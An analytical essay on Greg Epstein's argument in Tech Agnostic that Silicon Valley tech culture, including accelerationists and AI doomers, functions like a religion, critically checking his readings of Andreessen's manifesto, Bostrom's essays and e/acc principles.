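# Greg M. Epstein on techno-optimism and accelerationism as religious belief

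## What Epstein means by calling tech a religion

Greg M. Epstein is the humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he advises nonreligious students on questions that others might take to a priest or a rabbi. He also wrote *Good Without God*, a bestseller about what nonreligious people believe. For *Tech Agnostic* (2024), he interviewed nearly two hundred people, including investors, gig workers, clergy and historians. He argues in the book that the technology culture of Silicon Valley has become the most powerful religion in the world. Part of his argument is that people who want artificial intelligence built as fast as possible and people who fear it will kill everyone both hold beliefs about the future that look a lot like religious ones. Whether he is right depends largely on what he means by religion.

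### A broad definition

Epstein's working definition of religion is the mix of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs by which people bind themselves together and find meaning in a world that might otherwise seem to have none. He deliberately does not require a god or anything supernatural, having argued for years against atheist writers such as Richard Dawkins that many devout people treat dogma as an afterthought. He adds a second definition from the Catholic theologian John F. Haught, who describes religion as a search for reassurance in the face of fate, death and guilt. Haught's believers look for it in another dimension of reality, infinite and mysterious. Epstein suggests that the internet can also carry people into another dimension. The comparison is fairly weak, because Haught means an ultimate reality beyond the everyday one, and most of what people do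 online, such as shopping, emailing and arguing, is ordinary.

A broad definition of religion risks including too much. When Epstein asked people what else resembles a religion, the answers included veganism, the Grateful Dead, elk hunting and South Indian cinema. He replies that technology differs in scale. A football team might also count as a religion, but only as a minor cult, while technology companies have billions of customers who use their products almost every minute. But scale can show that a religion matters only if there is already another reason to call it a religion. Electricity reaches more people than smartphones do, and nobody calls it a religion. The case for calling tech a religion therefore has to rest on what people in Silicon Valley believe, and an investor with a vision of the future is much better evidence of that than the average phone owner.

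Epstein openly uses "religion" in a Western, Christian-centred sense. In his telling, Christians created the modern concept and applied it to other traditions, which made Christianity look like the norm and everything else like a deviation. Nobody set out to found Hinduism or Buddhism as "a religion". He keeps the Christian sense because he wants readers to notice how much power Christianity gained by becoming the model for the category. The choice is reasonable, but it limits what the comparison can show. Someone who looks for heaven, hell and an apocalypse in Silicon Valley will probably find them, but will learn little about whether its culture resembles, say, Buddhism.

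### Literal or metaphor?

Epstein asks himself whether he means the claim that tech is a religion literally or as an elaborate and annoying metaphor, and answers "Yes." In *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024), he explained to Justin Hendrix that he means both. He means that people currently have no better concept than religion for the way technology shapes their lives. Silicon Valley is not a religion in the way that Way of the Future was, a church that former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a godhead based on AI. Epstein concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and adds that even two ordinary religions never match perfectly.

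This modest claim is defensible, but Epstein doesn't always stick to it. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), he calls the futurist beliefs behind AI a more influential religion than most in the world today, without mentioning metaphor. That stronger claim needs more support than a list of resemblances.

Erhardt Graeff, who studies technology as a social and cultural phenomenon, found the modest version useful. Graeff (2025) argues in *Tech Agnostic book review* that scholars who describe technology as "culture" or as a "system" often miss the role of belief, and so treat people with strange ideas about the future as dupes of some huckster. The religious lens corrects for that. But Graeff also thought the main argument could have fit in an essay, and learned nothing new from the book about technology's ethical pitfalls.

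### Tech and technology

Epstein criticizes "Tech", which he distinguishes from technology. Technology is as old as humanity, and his examples include midwifery, the taming of fire, aspirin and vaccines. He says he wouldn't know how to write a book against it. Tech is the culture, companies and beliefs of Silicon Valley, and it is recent. Use of the word "tech" took off in the 1980s with personal computing. He points out that English speakers talk about "technologies" but not "techs". "Tech is one," he writes, which sounds like a joking reference to monotheism.

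Epstein associates Tech with several convictions, including that digital communication can connect every human being to every other and that people can build machines so powerful that they become new gods. For the book's purposes, he treats AI and Tech as more or less interchangeable.

Epstein objects to calling tech just an industry because, he says, every industry is now a tech industry. He consulted the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who pointed out that the technology sector's share of the economy leaves out the ways General Motors, J. P. Morgan and the corner store use technology. That is true, but it undercuts the distinction Epstein has just drawn. A carmaker's use of software shows how far technology has spread, but not that the carmaker, or anyone who works there, has adopted the beliefs of Silicon Valley.

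The distinction matters to Epstein because it is also what he claims is new about his argument. The media critic Neil Postman argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Americans had largely replaced religion with faith in technology because planes fly and penicillin cures, whereas prayer offers no such visible results. In *American Technological Sublime* (1994), the historian David Nye described the awe Americans felt before bridges, skyscrapers and the Apollo rockets, a feeling usually associated with religion. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the drive to invent to the wish for spiritual perfection. He hoped that people would give up the otherworldly dreams and keep the useful machines.

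"Religion and Technology: A New Phase" (1997), by the theologians Harvey Cox and Anne Foerst, is the closest to Epstein's concerns. Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, had predicted that humans would soon create a computerised form of life far superior to themselves. Cox and Foerst classed this prediction as eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the last things.

Epstein says that these authors wrote about the religion of technology, while he writes about the religion of Tech, which has since surrounded people to a degree nobody in the 1990s could have pictured. Tech has indeed grown, but the reading of AI predictions as eschatology already existed in 1997. He mainly adds the claim that this religion is now the dominant one and a much fuller account of its practices. When he spoke to Foerst in 2022, she didn't dispute that today's tech is a religion, but she called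 it "not a particularly satisfying" one.

### The parts of the religion

Epstein looks for a theology, doctrines, a hierarchy, rituals and an apocalypse in Tech. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), he describes a theology as a religion's grand narrative and doctrines as its specific beliefs, such as a belief in heaven or in the wheel of Dharma.

Epstein describes tech's theology as a story of growth without limit. Its symbols, like the crucifix or the Star of David, are the "hockey stick" graph and the invisible hand of the market. The hockey stick is a curve that founders show to investors, in which profits, users or anything else that can grow stays flat for a while and then rises steeply. The invisible hand is Adam Smith's image for how people who pursue their own gain in a market can end up serving everyone. Epstein thinks the phrase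 sounds religious when people stop to listen to it.

One religious doctrine Epstein finds in tech is hell. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, adapted from the book, he retells the story of Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In it, a future superintelligent AI wants to do as much good as possible, and therefore wants to exist as early as possible. It might then decide to torture forever anyone who had heard about it and failed to help build it, because the threat would give people today a reason to hurry. Epstein calls this "AI hell", and the resemblance is hard to deny. He also ranks the Basilisk above Way of the Future as a belief community, which is much harder to accept. His evidence is that the post distressed some readers and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder,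 banned discussion of it, but people can be frightened by an idea without forming a community around it.

In the hierarchy Epstein describes, founders, investors and engineers take the place of clergy, and ordinary users are at the bottom. According to Gralla's *Book Review* in the online magazine The Arts Fuse, he reports that more than 83 percent of tech executives are white, 80 percent are men, and white men control 93 percent of venture capital. (Calcalist's interview with him, *When technology becomes religion*, gives the last figure as 96 percent.) He compares tech leaders, who attribute their position to merit, with priests who attribute theirs to God. The figures do show a hierarchy, but banks and law firms also have hierarchies and justify them by merit, so this part of the comparison does little to distinguish a religion from any other powerful institution.

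His example of ritual is checking the phone. In *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?* (2024), he writes that he genuflects before a "stained-glass black mirror altar" a couple of hundred times a day. (In the book, he opens his phone 532 times in a week, or 76 times a day.) Daniel Barcay, a host of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, objected that the state of mind could hardly be more different, since prayer is contemplative and scrolling is compulsive. Epstein answered that people often turn to both for the same reason, to escape from stress. Barcay's co-host, Aza Raskin, still thought "compulsion" was the better word, but granted that people who scroll are letting something outside themselves decide what the world means, as believers do. That seems about right, and it makes the phone a weaker example than Epstein wants, because people who pray generally know that they are praying.

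Epstein went to Detroit, where thousands of surveillance cameras feed the police, for his account of the tech apocalypse. His guide, the privacy researcher Chris Gilliard, told him that the apocalypse is already here and "just unevenly distributed". The line describes well who gets watched, but it changes the meaning of "apocalypse" from a predicted end of the world to a harm that some people already suffer, and only the first meaning is much like the Book of Revelation.

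### Constantine and the capitalism objection

Epstein opens the book in the year 312, with Constantine about to fight his brother-in-law Maxentius for control of Rome. According to the early church historian Eusebius, Constantine noticed that earlier emperors who relied on many gods had come to bad ends, so he looked for a god better able to help him. He had his men paint a Christian symbol on their shields, and he won. Epstein tells the story in the language of start-ups, with a value proposition, a rebrand and a pivot. His point is that Christianity was one small cult among many until a ruler found it useful, after which it took over an empire and eventually shaped the lives of billions. He thinks tech has made the same jump, from garage project to dominant power.

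Epstein's comparison with Constantine works well as a story about power, but it is not evidence that Tech is a religion, because it assumes this from the start. Epstein also passes over the fact that Constantine eventually converted formally, whereas nobody has to profess anything to buy a phone.

Epstein also uses the story to answer a complaint he heard repeatedly in his interviews, that tech is just part of capitalism and capitalism is the real religion. One of his two replies, given in the book, is that technology is older than capitalism, since people had spears and aqueducts long before they had global commerce. This reply fails by his own distinction, because the religion is supposed to be Tech, which dates from the late twentieth century and is much younger than capitalism.

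His other reply is that Tech has absorbed capitalism. In The Ink's *Tech is a religion. It needs a reformation* (2024), he first fully grants the objection ("yes, we're just looking at capitalism"), then describes Tech as a sect of capitalism that has taken over the whole, much as a minor cult took over Rome. He says that no form of capitalism separate from Silicon Valley survives.

This is better, but his choice of symbols is a problem. One of them, the invisible hand, belonged to economics long before computers existed. In *Technology will never be a god*, Barbour calls it a secular version of divine Providence. He also points out that capitalism's defenders have presented it as a moral project since the eighteenth century, when some of them argued that commerce would turn unruly passions into rational interests. On this view, a company that promises to improve humanity while making money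 is doing something quite old. Barbour finds the comparison with religion useful up to a point, but forced when Epstein reaches for every parallel he can find.

Capitalism didn't generally include promises of an end to death or of a mind greater than any human one. Those hopes are distinctive, so Epstein's second reply holds up for the people who have them, but much less for everyone else who sells or uses software.

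Gralla says more bluntly that tech "isn't a religion. It's a hard-nosed business", and that it needs prosecutors and strict regulation. But something can be both a religion and a business, as the medieval church was when it collected rents. Epstein told Hendrix that he too wants regulation, along with the break-up of the most powerful companies.

### Who the camps are

Accelerationists want developers to build AI and other technology as fast as they can. They mostly think that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity and will bring enormous benefits if left unregulated. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online accelerationist movement that began in 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen prefers the term techno-optimism for his view that technology and markets drive nearly all human progress and that nobody should slow them down. He set out this view in a manifesto in 2023.

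Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Part of it gives priority to the risk of human extinction from AI, while other parts work on poverty or animal welfare. The name "effective accelerationism" is a dig at it. "Doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. Yudkowsky is among the best known, and Religion News Service reports his argument that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Epstein tends to group effective altruists with doomers, and spoke to Hendrix of "the effective altruist movement and other doomers". The estimate he quoted from an effective altruist careers website, a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI this century, is alarming but far from Yudkowsky's view.

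## How Epstein reads Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16, 2023. It is about 5,200 words long (Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*) and consists mostly of short declarations, often one sentence each. A year later, Epstein said on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that Andreessen was still "preaching this particular gospel".

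### Growth, markets and enemies

Andreessen starts from the claim that societies, like sharks, must grow or die. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are falling in developed countries and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy, because buyers and sellers know things that no central planner could. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it creates, while the rest goes to society.

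Andreessen calls technology and markets together the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Prices fall, buyers have money left over, entrepreneurs invent new things to sell them, and the process repeats. He defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep this spiral going forever. The spiral runs on intelligence and energy, so he wants far more of both, through AI and nuclear power. He wants everyone to reach the rich world's level of energy use first, and then to have a thousand times more. He thinks that if intelligence and energy became cheap enough, physical goods would cost as little as pencils. He also thinks the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more, and that people would eventually settle other planets.

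Andreessen writes that techno-optimists "are not Utopians". He says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which means taking people as they are and testing ideas against experience. He believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and says that change happens only at the margin. The denial is partly justified, because he describes no final state in which people become perfect and history stops. But he has also just proposed to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", which seems inconsistent with marginal change.

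He then lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include stagnation, socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies and the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold back a technology when its harms are uncertain. Andreessen also sees a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". (The last is the industry's term for protecting users from abuse and other harm online.)

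### Checking the quotations

In the book's introduction, Epstein notes that the words "we believe" appear in the manifesto 113 times. His count is correct. He could also have cited Andreessen's announcement that he brings "the good news", which is what "gospel" means, and his reference to "fallen humanity". Max Olson, a sympathetic reader who shared the manifesto on Substack, said it closely matched his own belief system and asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

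Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of 56 names headed "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism," which he offers as a reading list in place of footnotes. He isn't on it, so Epstein is wrong to write that investors like Andreessen "pronounce themselves" the patron saints of techno-optimism. The list includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol, along with an e/acc account called BasedBeffJezos and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. They hardly share a creed. Ray Kurzweil, who is also listed, expects technology to end death, while Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, is listed too and, according to Gilman (2026) in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. Epstein's mistake makes Andreessen look vainer than he was, but it doesn't hurt the comparison with religion much, because ordinary believers look up to saints and don't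 usually claim to be saints themselves.

Epstein also quotes Andreessen as boasting that the techno-capital machine is perhaps "the most pro-human thing" in existence and that it is "liberating" the human soul. Epstein presents this as a single quotation with ellipses, but it joins passages that are far apart. Andreessen calls the machine pro-human in his section on markets and technology. Much later, after sections on energy, abundance and values, he calls technology in general "liberatory" of human potential, the soul and the spirit. He never describes a machine that saves souls. A few lines before that later passage, he says that material abundance "opens the space for religion", which suggests he sees religion as something people do with the freedom technology gives them. He even defends markets by saying they give useful work to people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

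In the most important quotation, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, if people had not been stopped from building it, are "a form of murder". Epstein quotes these two sentences accurately but leaves out the ones just before them, where Andreessen says that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire".

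### The argument from heaven

Epstein's use of the "murder" line depends on a larger argument about heaven. In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, Epstein argues that heaven can be a beautiful idea, but a tyrant can use it to tell suffering people to stop complaining and obey, because paradise awaits them. He thinks AI's promoters do something similar when they describe a future so good that nothing in the present compares with it. Delaying that future then becomes a terrible wrong, because so many would lose so much. By comparison, AI's carbon emissions or its use in disinformation seem too small to mention, and people stop mentioning them. Epstein calls this "precisely the agenda" behind the belief in a tech heaven.

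"Agenda" implies that someone intends the distraction, and Epstein offers no evidence of that. The reasoning also has a gap, because a great future good excuses a present harm only if preventing the harm would delay the good or make it less likely. Someone who believes in a glorious AI future can still want data centres to run on clean power.

Researchers can test whether talk about the far future distracts people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human-like, describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about AI's current harms. This is some evidence against Epstein's view, although the participants read about catastrophe rather than a future paradise. The review also notes that funders and governments might still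 neglect present harms even if ordinary readers don't.

Epstein's main example of the heaven argument is an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Epstein's summary, anyone who fails to pump billions into AI companies now is denying billions of AI "people" their birth, and might be committing genocide. He told Publishers Weekly that, in Bostrom's view, "we are essentially murdering them". Epstein says Andreessen "makes the same case" in the manifesto.

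### What Bostrom actually concluded

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) describes an immense future good: the lives that the unused energy of stars could support. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Computers built around each star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If each of them lives for about a century, then every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so that is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

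Bostrom repeats the calculation for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. He assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom argues that these figures don't justify extreme haste, although he acknowledges that they seem to. A delay would lose only part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasted a billion equally valuable years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of its value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would be worth at least as much. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian should accept a thousand-year pause in AI development to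 reduce the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

For standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, Bostrom makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Epstein therefore nearly reverses the essay's argument. Bostrom also calls delay an "opportunity cost", the economist's term for a forgone benefit, and never murder or genocide. Most of his readers seem to have understood him. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a site for effective altruists, notes that writers who use the phrase typically mean the loss from never reaching the stars rather than from reaching them late.

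### Whose deaths?

Andreessen's "murder" sentence is about people who die in car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, not people who will never exist. He never mentions future digital people in the manifesto. The difference matters morally because most people think letting someone die is much worse than failing to create someone new. A reader can reject every number in *Astronomical Waste* and still believe that delaying a cancer drug leads to deaths.

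Aza Raskin had described this idea to Epstein on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. He said people in Silicon Valley talk about an "invisible graveyard" of everyone who will die if cancer drugs and self-driving cars arrive late. Epstein replied that there was also an anxiety about "the much longer term future". He quoted Andreessen's "murder" line to illustrate it, but that line is a clear example of the invisible graveyard.

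Bostrom has made an argument closer to Andreessen's than the one Epstein cites. Near the end of the 2003 essay, he considers people who care about those already alive but not about adding new lives. He says they have more reason to want faster progress, because people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive. He develops this argument at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that appeared after Epstein's book. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

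In the paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

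This startling result sounds much more like Andreessen than anything in the 2003 essay does. But the simple model offers only two choices, launching now or never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the danger over time, waiting is often better, sometimes by several years. In many of the cases he considers, he favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. So even on the version of the argument most favourable to speed, it is false that *any* slowdown costs lives, because some slowdowns save them.

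Andreessen leaves that possibility out. The day after the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end", and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. The second question was better in 2023 than it is now, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for a global ban on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms, as Bostrom notes. Such a ban could well delay some medical uses. Andreessen's "any" is still far too broad, since it would cover delaying an image generator as well as a system that designs drugs. And "murder" normally means intentional killing. Some patients may die because a regulator holds back a medical system for more safety tests, but the regulator is trying to save others.

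### What survives

Epstein could have found better support for his argument elsewhere in the manifesto. The 50 billion people and the settled planets sound more like heaven than fewer car crashes do. The list of enemies supports his worry about present harms better than the "murder" line does, because Andreessen puts "sustainability" and "trust and safety" among the names of a campaign against life itself. Andreessen does address the environment, arguing that nuclear power can supply almost unlimited clean energy and that rich, technologically advanced societies look after nature better than poor ones. But he doesn't discuss AI's emissions, and he mentions false information online only indirectly, through his complaints about speech control.

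Epstein also doubts that everyone will share in the promised abundance. Discussing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he told Hendrix that it often goes to tech's "high priests". Andreessen would presumably cite Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. Both could be right, since 2 percent of an enormous sum can make a few people extraordinarily rich. Nordhaus's estimate also describes past technologies, and AI may differ.

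The manifesto may be most like a creed in how Andreessen treats people who disagree. He says that bad ideas have "captured" them, that they suffer from resentment and rage, and that techno-optimists must help them out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". A missionary might talk about unbelievers this way. This attitude fits badly with Andreessen's praise of free inquiry. He even quotes with approval the physicist Richard Feynman, who preferred questions without answers to answers that nobody may question.

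Still, a person can state a true belief in the style of a creed. AI would prevent just as many car crashes if Andreessen had written "we estimate" 113 times. Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, similarly objected to Epstein that a claim isn't distorted just because it is grand. Epstein answered that the grand story draws attention away from present problems, such as data centres near Mexico City that use water farmers need. That is a serious complaint about priorities, but AI could still save a great many lives despite such problems. Epstein partly accepts this. Speaking to Hendrix, he repeated Neil Postman's point that penicillin works in a way that prayer doesn't. Judging whether AI will work against the causes of death Andreessen names requires evidence about particular systems, and Andreessen provides almost none.

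## Why he treats accelerationists and doomers as sects of one religion

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had been deeply worried that AI would wipe out humanity, and whose parents say he has a history of mental illness. People who work on AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack, but accelerationists accused doomers of radicalising the young. A month later, in a Religion News Service article on the dispute, Epstein compared the differences between the two camps to "internecine skirmishes" between "sects or denominations". He said each side is so "deeply confident that their view of AI justifies almost anything", and added, "They really want to convert us all."

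Epstein makes this comparison mainly in interviews. In the introduction to *Tech Agnostic*, he quotes Andreessen's manifesto and, a few lines later, an effective altruist estimate of the risk of extinction, but he doesn't mention effective accelerationism by name.

He also wasn't the first to see a religious split. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (The Economist, 2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell described one sect that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike forces. Farrell traced both to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades and that ordinary human history would then end. Vinge thought the result might be delightful or awful. Ray Kurzweil took up the hopeful version and Eliezer Yudkowsky the frightening one. If Farrell is right, the camps began as two readings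 of the same prediction, and that shared origin is a better reason to call them sects than a list of resemblances.

### What effective accelerationists believe

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement in The New Atlantis, he admits the announcement was partly a "shitpost", or deliberately silly provocation. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among those who took an interest. According to Fortune (2023), Forbes identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the AI hardware company Extropic.

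In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the movement's philosophy on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. On their reading, matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well and reproduce, and intelligence helps them find more energy. Jezos and bayeslord see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources. They consider capitalism a kind of intelligence because it directs resources to the organisms most useful to civilisation. They argue that a civilisation with advanced AI could capture far more energy, and conclude that people should speed the process up and so follow the "will of the universe". They call the end point of this process the "technocapital singularity".

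Jezos and bayeslord oppose heavy regulation for a related reason. Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology, implies that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer that an economy adapts faster when many people try different things than when a government sets the rules. But natural selection works because unfit individuals die while the population survives. Doomers worry about an experiment that would kill the whole population, and the theorem doesn't address that risk.

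In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres objects that England's physics theory is highly speculative and that England never extended it to economics. Torres also points out that something isn't good just because the universe tends towards it. A tendency towards disorder would be especially odd to follow, since people spend much of their lives resisting it.

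Farrell reports that effective accelerationists call their movement a "meta-religion". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Jezos and bayeslord, does not use that word, but it does refer to "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Epstein's case is easiest to make for the accelerationists, because they describe a universe with a will, a process that deserves faith and a final singularity, although it is hard to tell how much of this language is a joke.

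The founders also differ from Andreessen on humanity's future. Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine pro-human and wants many more people. The founders have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Jezos thinks intelligence must move into machines to reach the stars. Someone could reasonably want Andreessen's future and be horrified by Jezos's.

### Salvation and destruction

Epstein writes in the book's introduction that tech's twin promises are "that it alone can save us because it alone can destroy us." Many longtermists, the effective altruists who give priority to the far future, hold this view. Torres explains that they think well-designed AI could help humanity settle other galaxies and bring trillions of people into existence, while badly designed AI would kill everyone.

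Accelerationists accept only the first promise. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. He warns instead of disaster from too little technology, and calls deceleration "the real killer". Each camp therefore expects a catastrophe if the other gets its way, as do the opposing sides in many ordinary political disputes, such as those over nuclear weapons.

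Epstein's phrase applies best to people who don't quite belong to either camp. Farrell writes that Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that it wouldn't ignore the dangers of AI. Some of its staff later decided that it cared too much about the opportunities, and left to found Anthropic. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone, and that careful people should therefore build it first, sees the same power as a possible source of both destruction and rescue. Such people have had far more influence on AI than most accelerationists or doomers.

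### The argument from hell

Epstein told Hendrix that heaven and hell are "really motivational claims". People don't want to gamble their lives on hell being imaginary, so they accept teachings they might otherwise criticise. He thinks warnings of extinction work the same way. If someone says humanity is on a precipice and that only they can help him avoid it, he asked, "why shouldn't I follow them wherever they want to lead me?" He makes the corresponding argument about heaven, that a glorious future makes any delay seem terrible.

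But a Christian who fears hell can hope to escape it through faith, even if unbelievers don't. If AI kills everyone, it kills the doomers too, so nobody becomes safer by joining them. This weakens the argument, because the threat of extinction gives a leader less power over followers than the threat of hell gives a preacher.

A leader who claims that he alone knows the way is also hard to find in either group. After the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", so he wants people to rely on governments rather than on him. Jezos and bayeslord think that nobody understands a complex economy well enough to steer it. Hendrix read out a passage from the book about leaders who claim that "they alone know the way", but that passage is about authoritarian politicians. Yudkowsky's standing among rationalists supports Epstein a little more. Epstein calls him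 "a kind of prophetic hero" to them, and people can defer to a thinker even if he never asks them to.

Roko's Basilisk, the imagined AI that tortures those who failed to help create it, is much closer to hell because it does separate the saved from the damned. But anyone who obeyed its threat would help build AI, which would make them an accelerationist rather than a doomer. Accelerationists mostly appeal to AI's benefits instead, so the idea closest to hell in Epstein's account is not a doctrine of either sect.

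Epstein's example of how people profit from hell has a similar problem. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, he said that people raise money for data centres by telling others they will be "condemned" if they don't help. Doomers want fewer data centres, so they aren't the ones doing this.

### The 10 percent figure

To describe the doomers' hell, Epstein writes in the introduction that, according to the effective altruism movement and the billionaires who fund it, AI poses "no less than a 10 percent risk" of killing every human being within a century. In a footnote, he cites the May 2023 version of a web page by 80,000 Hours, the careers adviser for effective altruists. Speaking to Hendrix, he also mentioned *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord.

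Ord did estimate a risk of about one in ten from AI over the next hundred years, but that was the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. He also offered it as a rough guess that could easily be several times too high or too low. "No less than" makes it sound like a minimum, and "every single human being" narrows it to extinction. People in the movement also give different estimates.

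These corrections are small, and the figure remains very alarming. But it doesn't fit well with Epstein's claim about deep confidence. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe thinks it probably won't happen, whereas preachers don't usually describe hell as unlikely.

### Certainty and conversion

Verdon and Yudkowsky are much more confident than Ord, in opposite directions. Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. This is probably the best evidence that such confidence could justify "almost anything", and Torres has criticised him for it. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, including when they armed Ukraine. That is true, but a country should accept a higher risk of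 nuclear war only if the other danger is very grave and quite likely, so Yudkowsky's proposal depends heavily on his being right about AI.

Brennan also writes that effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means trying not to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. If someone calculates that they should commit genocide to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, they are far more likely to have made an error than to have found a justified genocide. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled point at which to stop. Even so, a group that worries openly about where its reasoning might lead is less fanatical than Epstein suggests.

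Accelerationists can also be more moderate than their slogans. Jezos has said that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death", yet he and bayeslord say they support work to align AI with human welfare. The New Atlantis reports that they object to letting fear guide the whole field.

Both camps want converts, but trade unions and environmental groups recruit too. Jezos ended his announcement with an invitation to join, and supporters add "e/acc" to their names online, much as believers might wear a cross. Torres has criticised effective altruists for raising money and courting influential communicators, and Brennan objects that all social movements do such things.

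Doomers have a practical reason to persuade everyone, or at least every government able to build advanced AI, because a ban fails if one capable country ignores it. Accelerationists can get most of what they want if governments leave them alone.

### Present harms

Epstein complained to Hendrix that the longtermists' dream of trillions of digital people lets them forget about climate change, racism and the oppression of women. Farrell makes a broader complaint about both camps, whose quarrel he calls an "attention-sucking black hole". He says existential risk and AI's promise took up the main event at the British government's 2023 AI summit, while other questions went to a sideshow called the "AI Fringe". Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found no such distraction among ordinary readers. They and Farrell could both be right, because his example concerns governments, which have to choose what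 goes on an agenda, but one summit is weak evidence that the quarrel distracts governments.

Brennan answers that the disagreement is mostly about facts. Anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their moral philosophy. Brennan adds that concern for the far future should make people take climate change more seriously, because Ord gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction. On that basis, longtermists should consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, but Brennan says they don't campaign for one because they think other threats are worse. Longtermism therefore doesn't require anyone to neglect the climate, though in practice longtermists put AI first.

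### Torres's family dispute

Torres groups the camps together for a different reason. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to use technology to transcend human limits, create superhuman intelligence or spread through space. Torres and Gebru argue that the seven overlap and drive the race to build human-level AI. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion and the quarrel between accelerationists and longtermists a family dispute.

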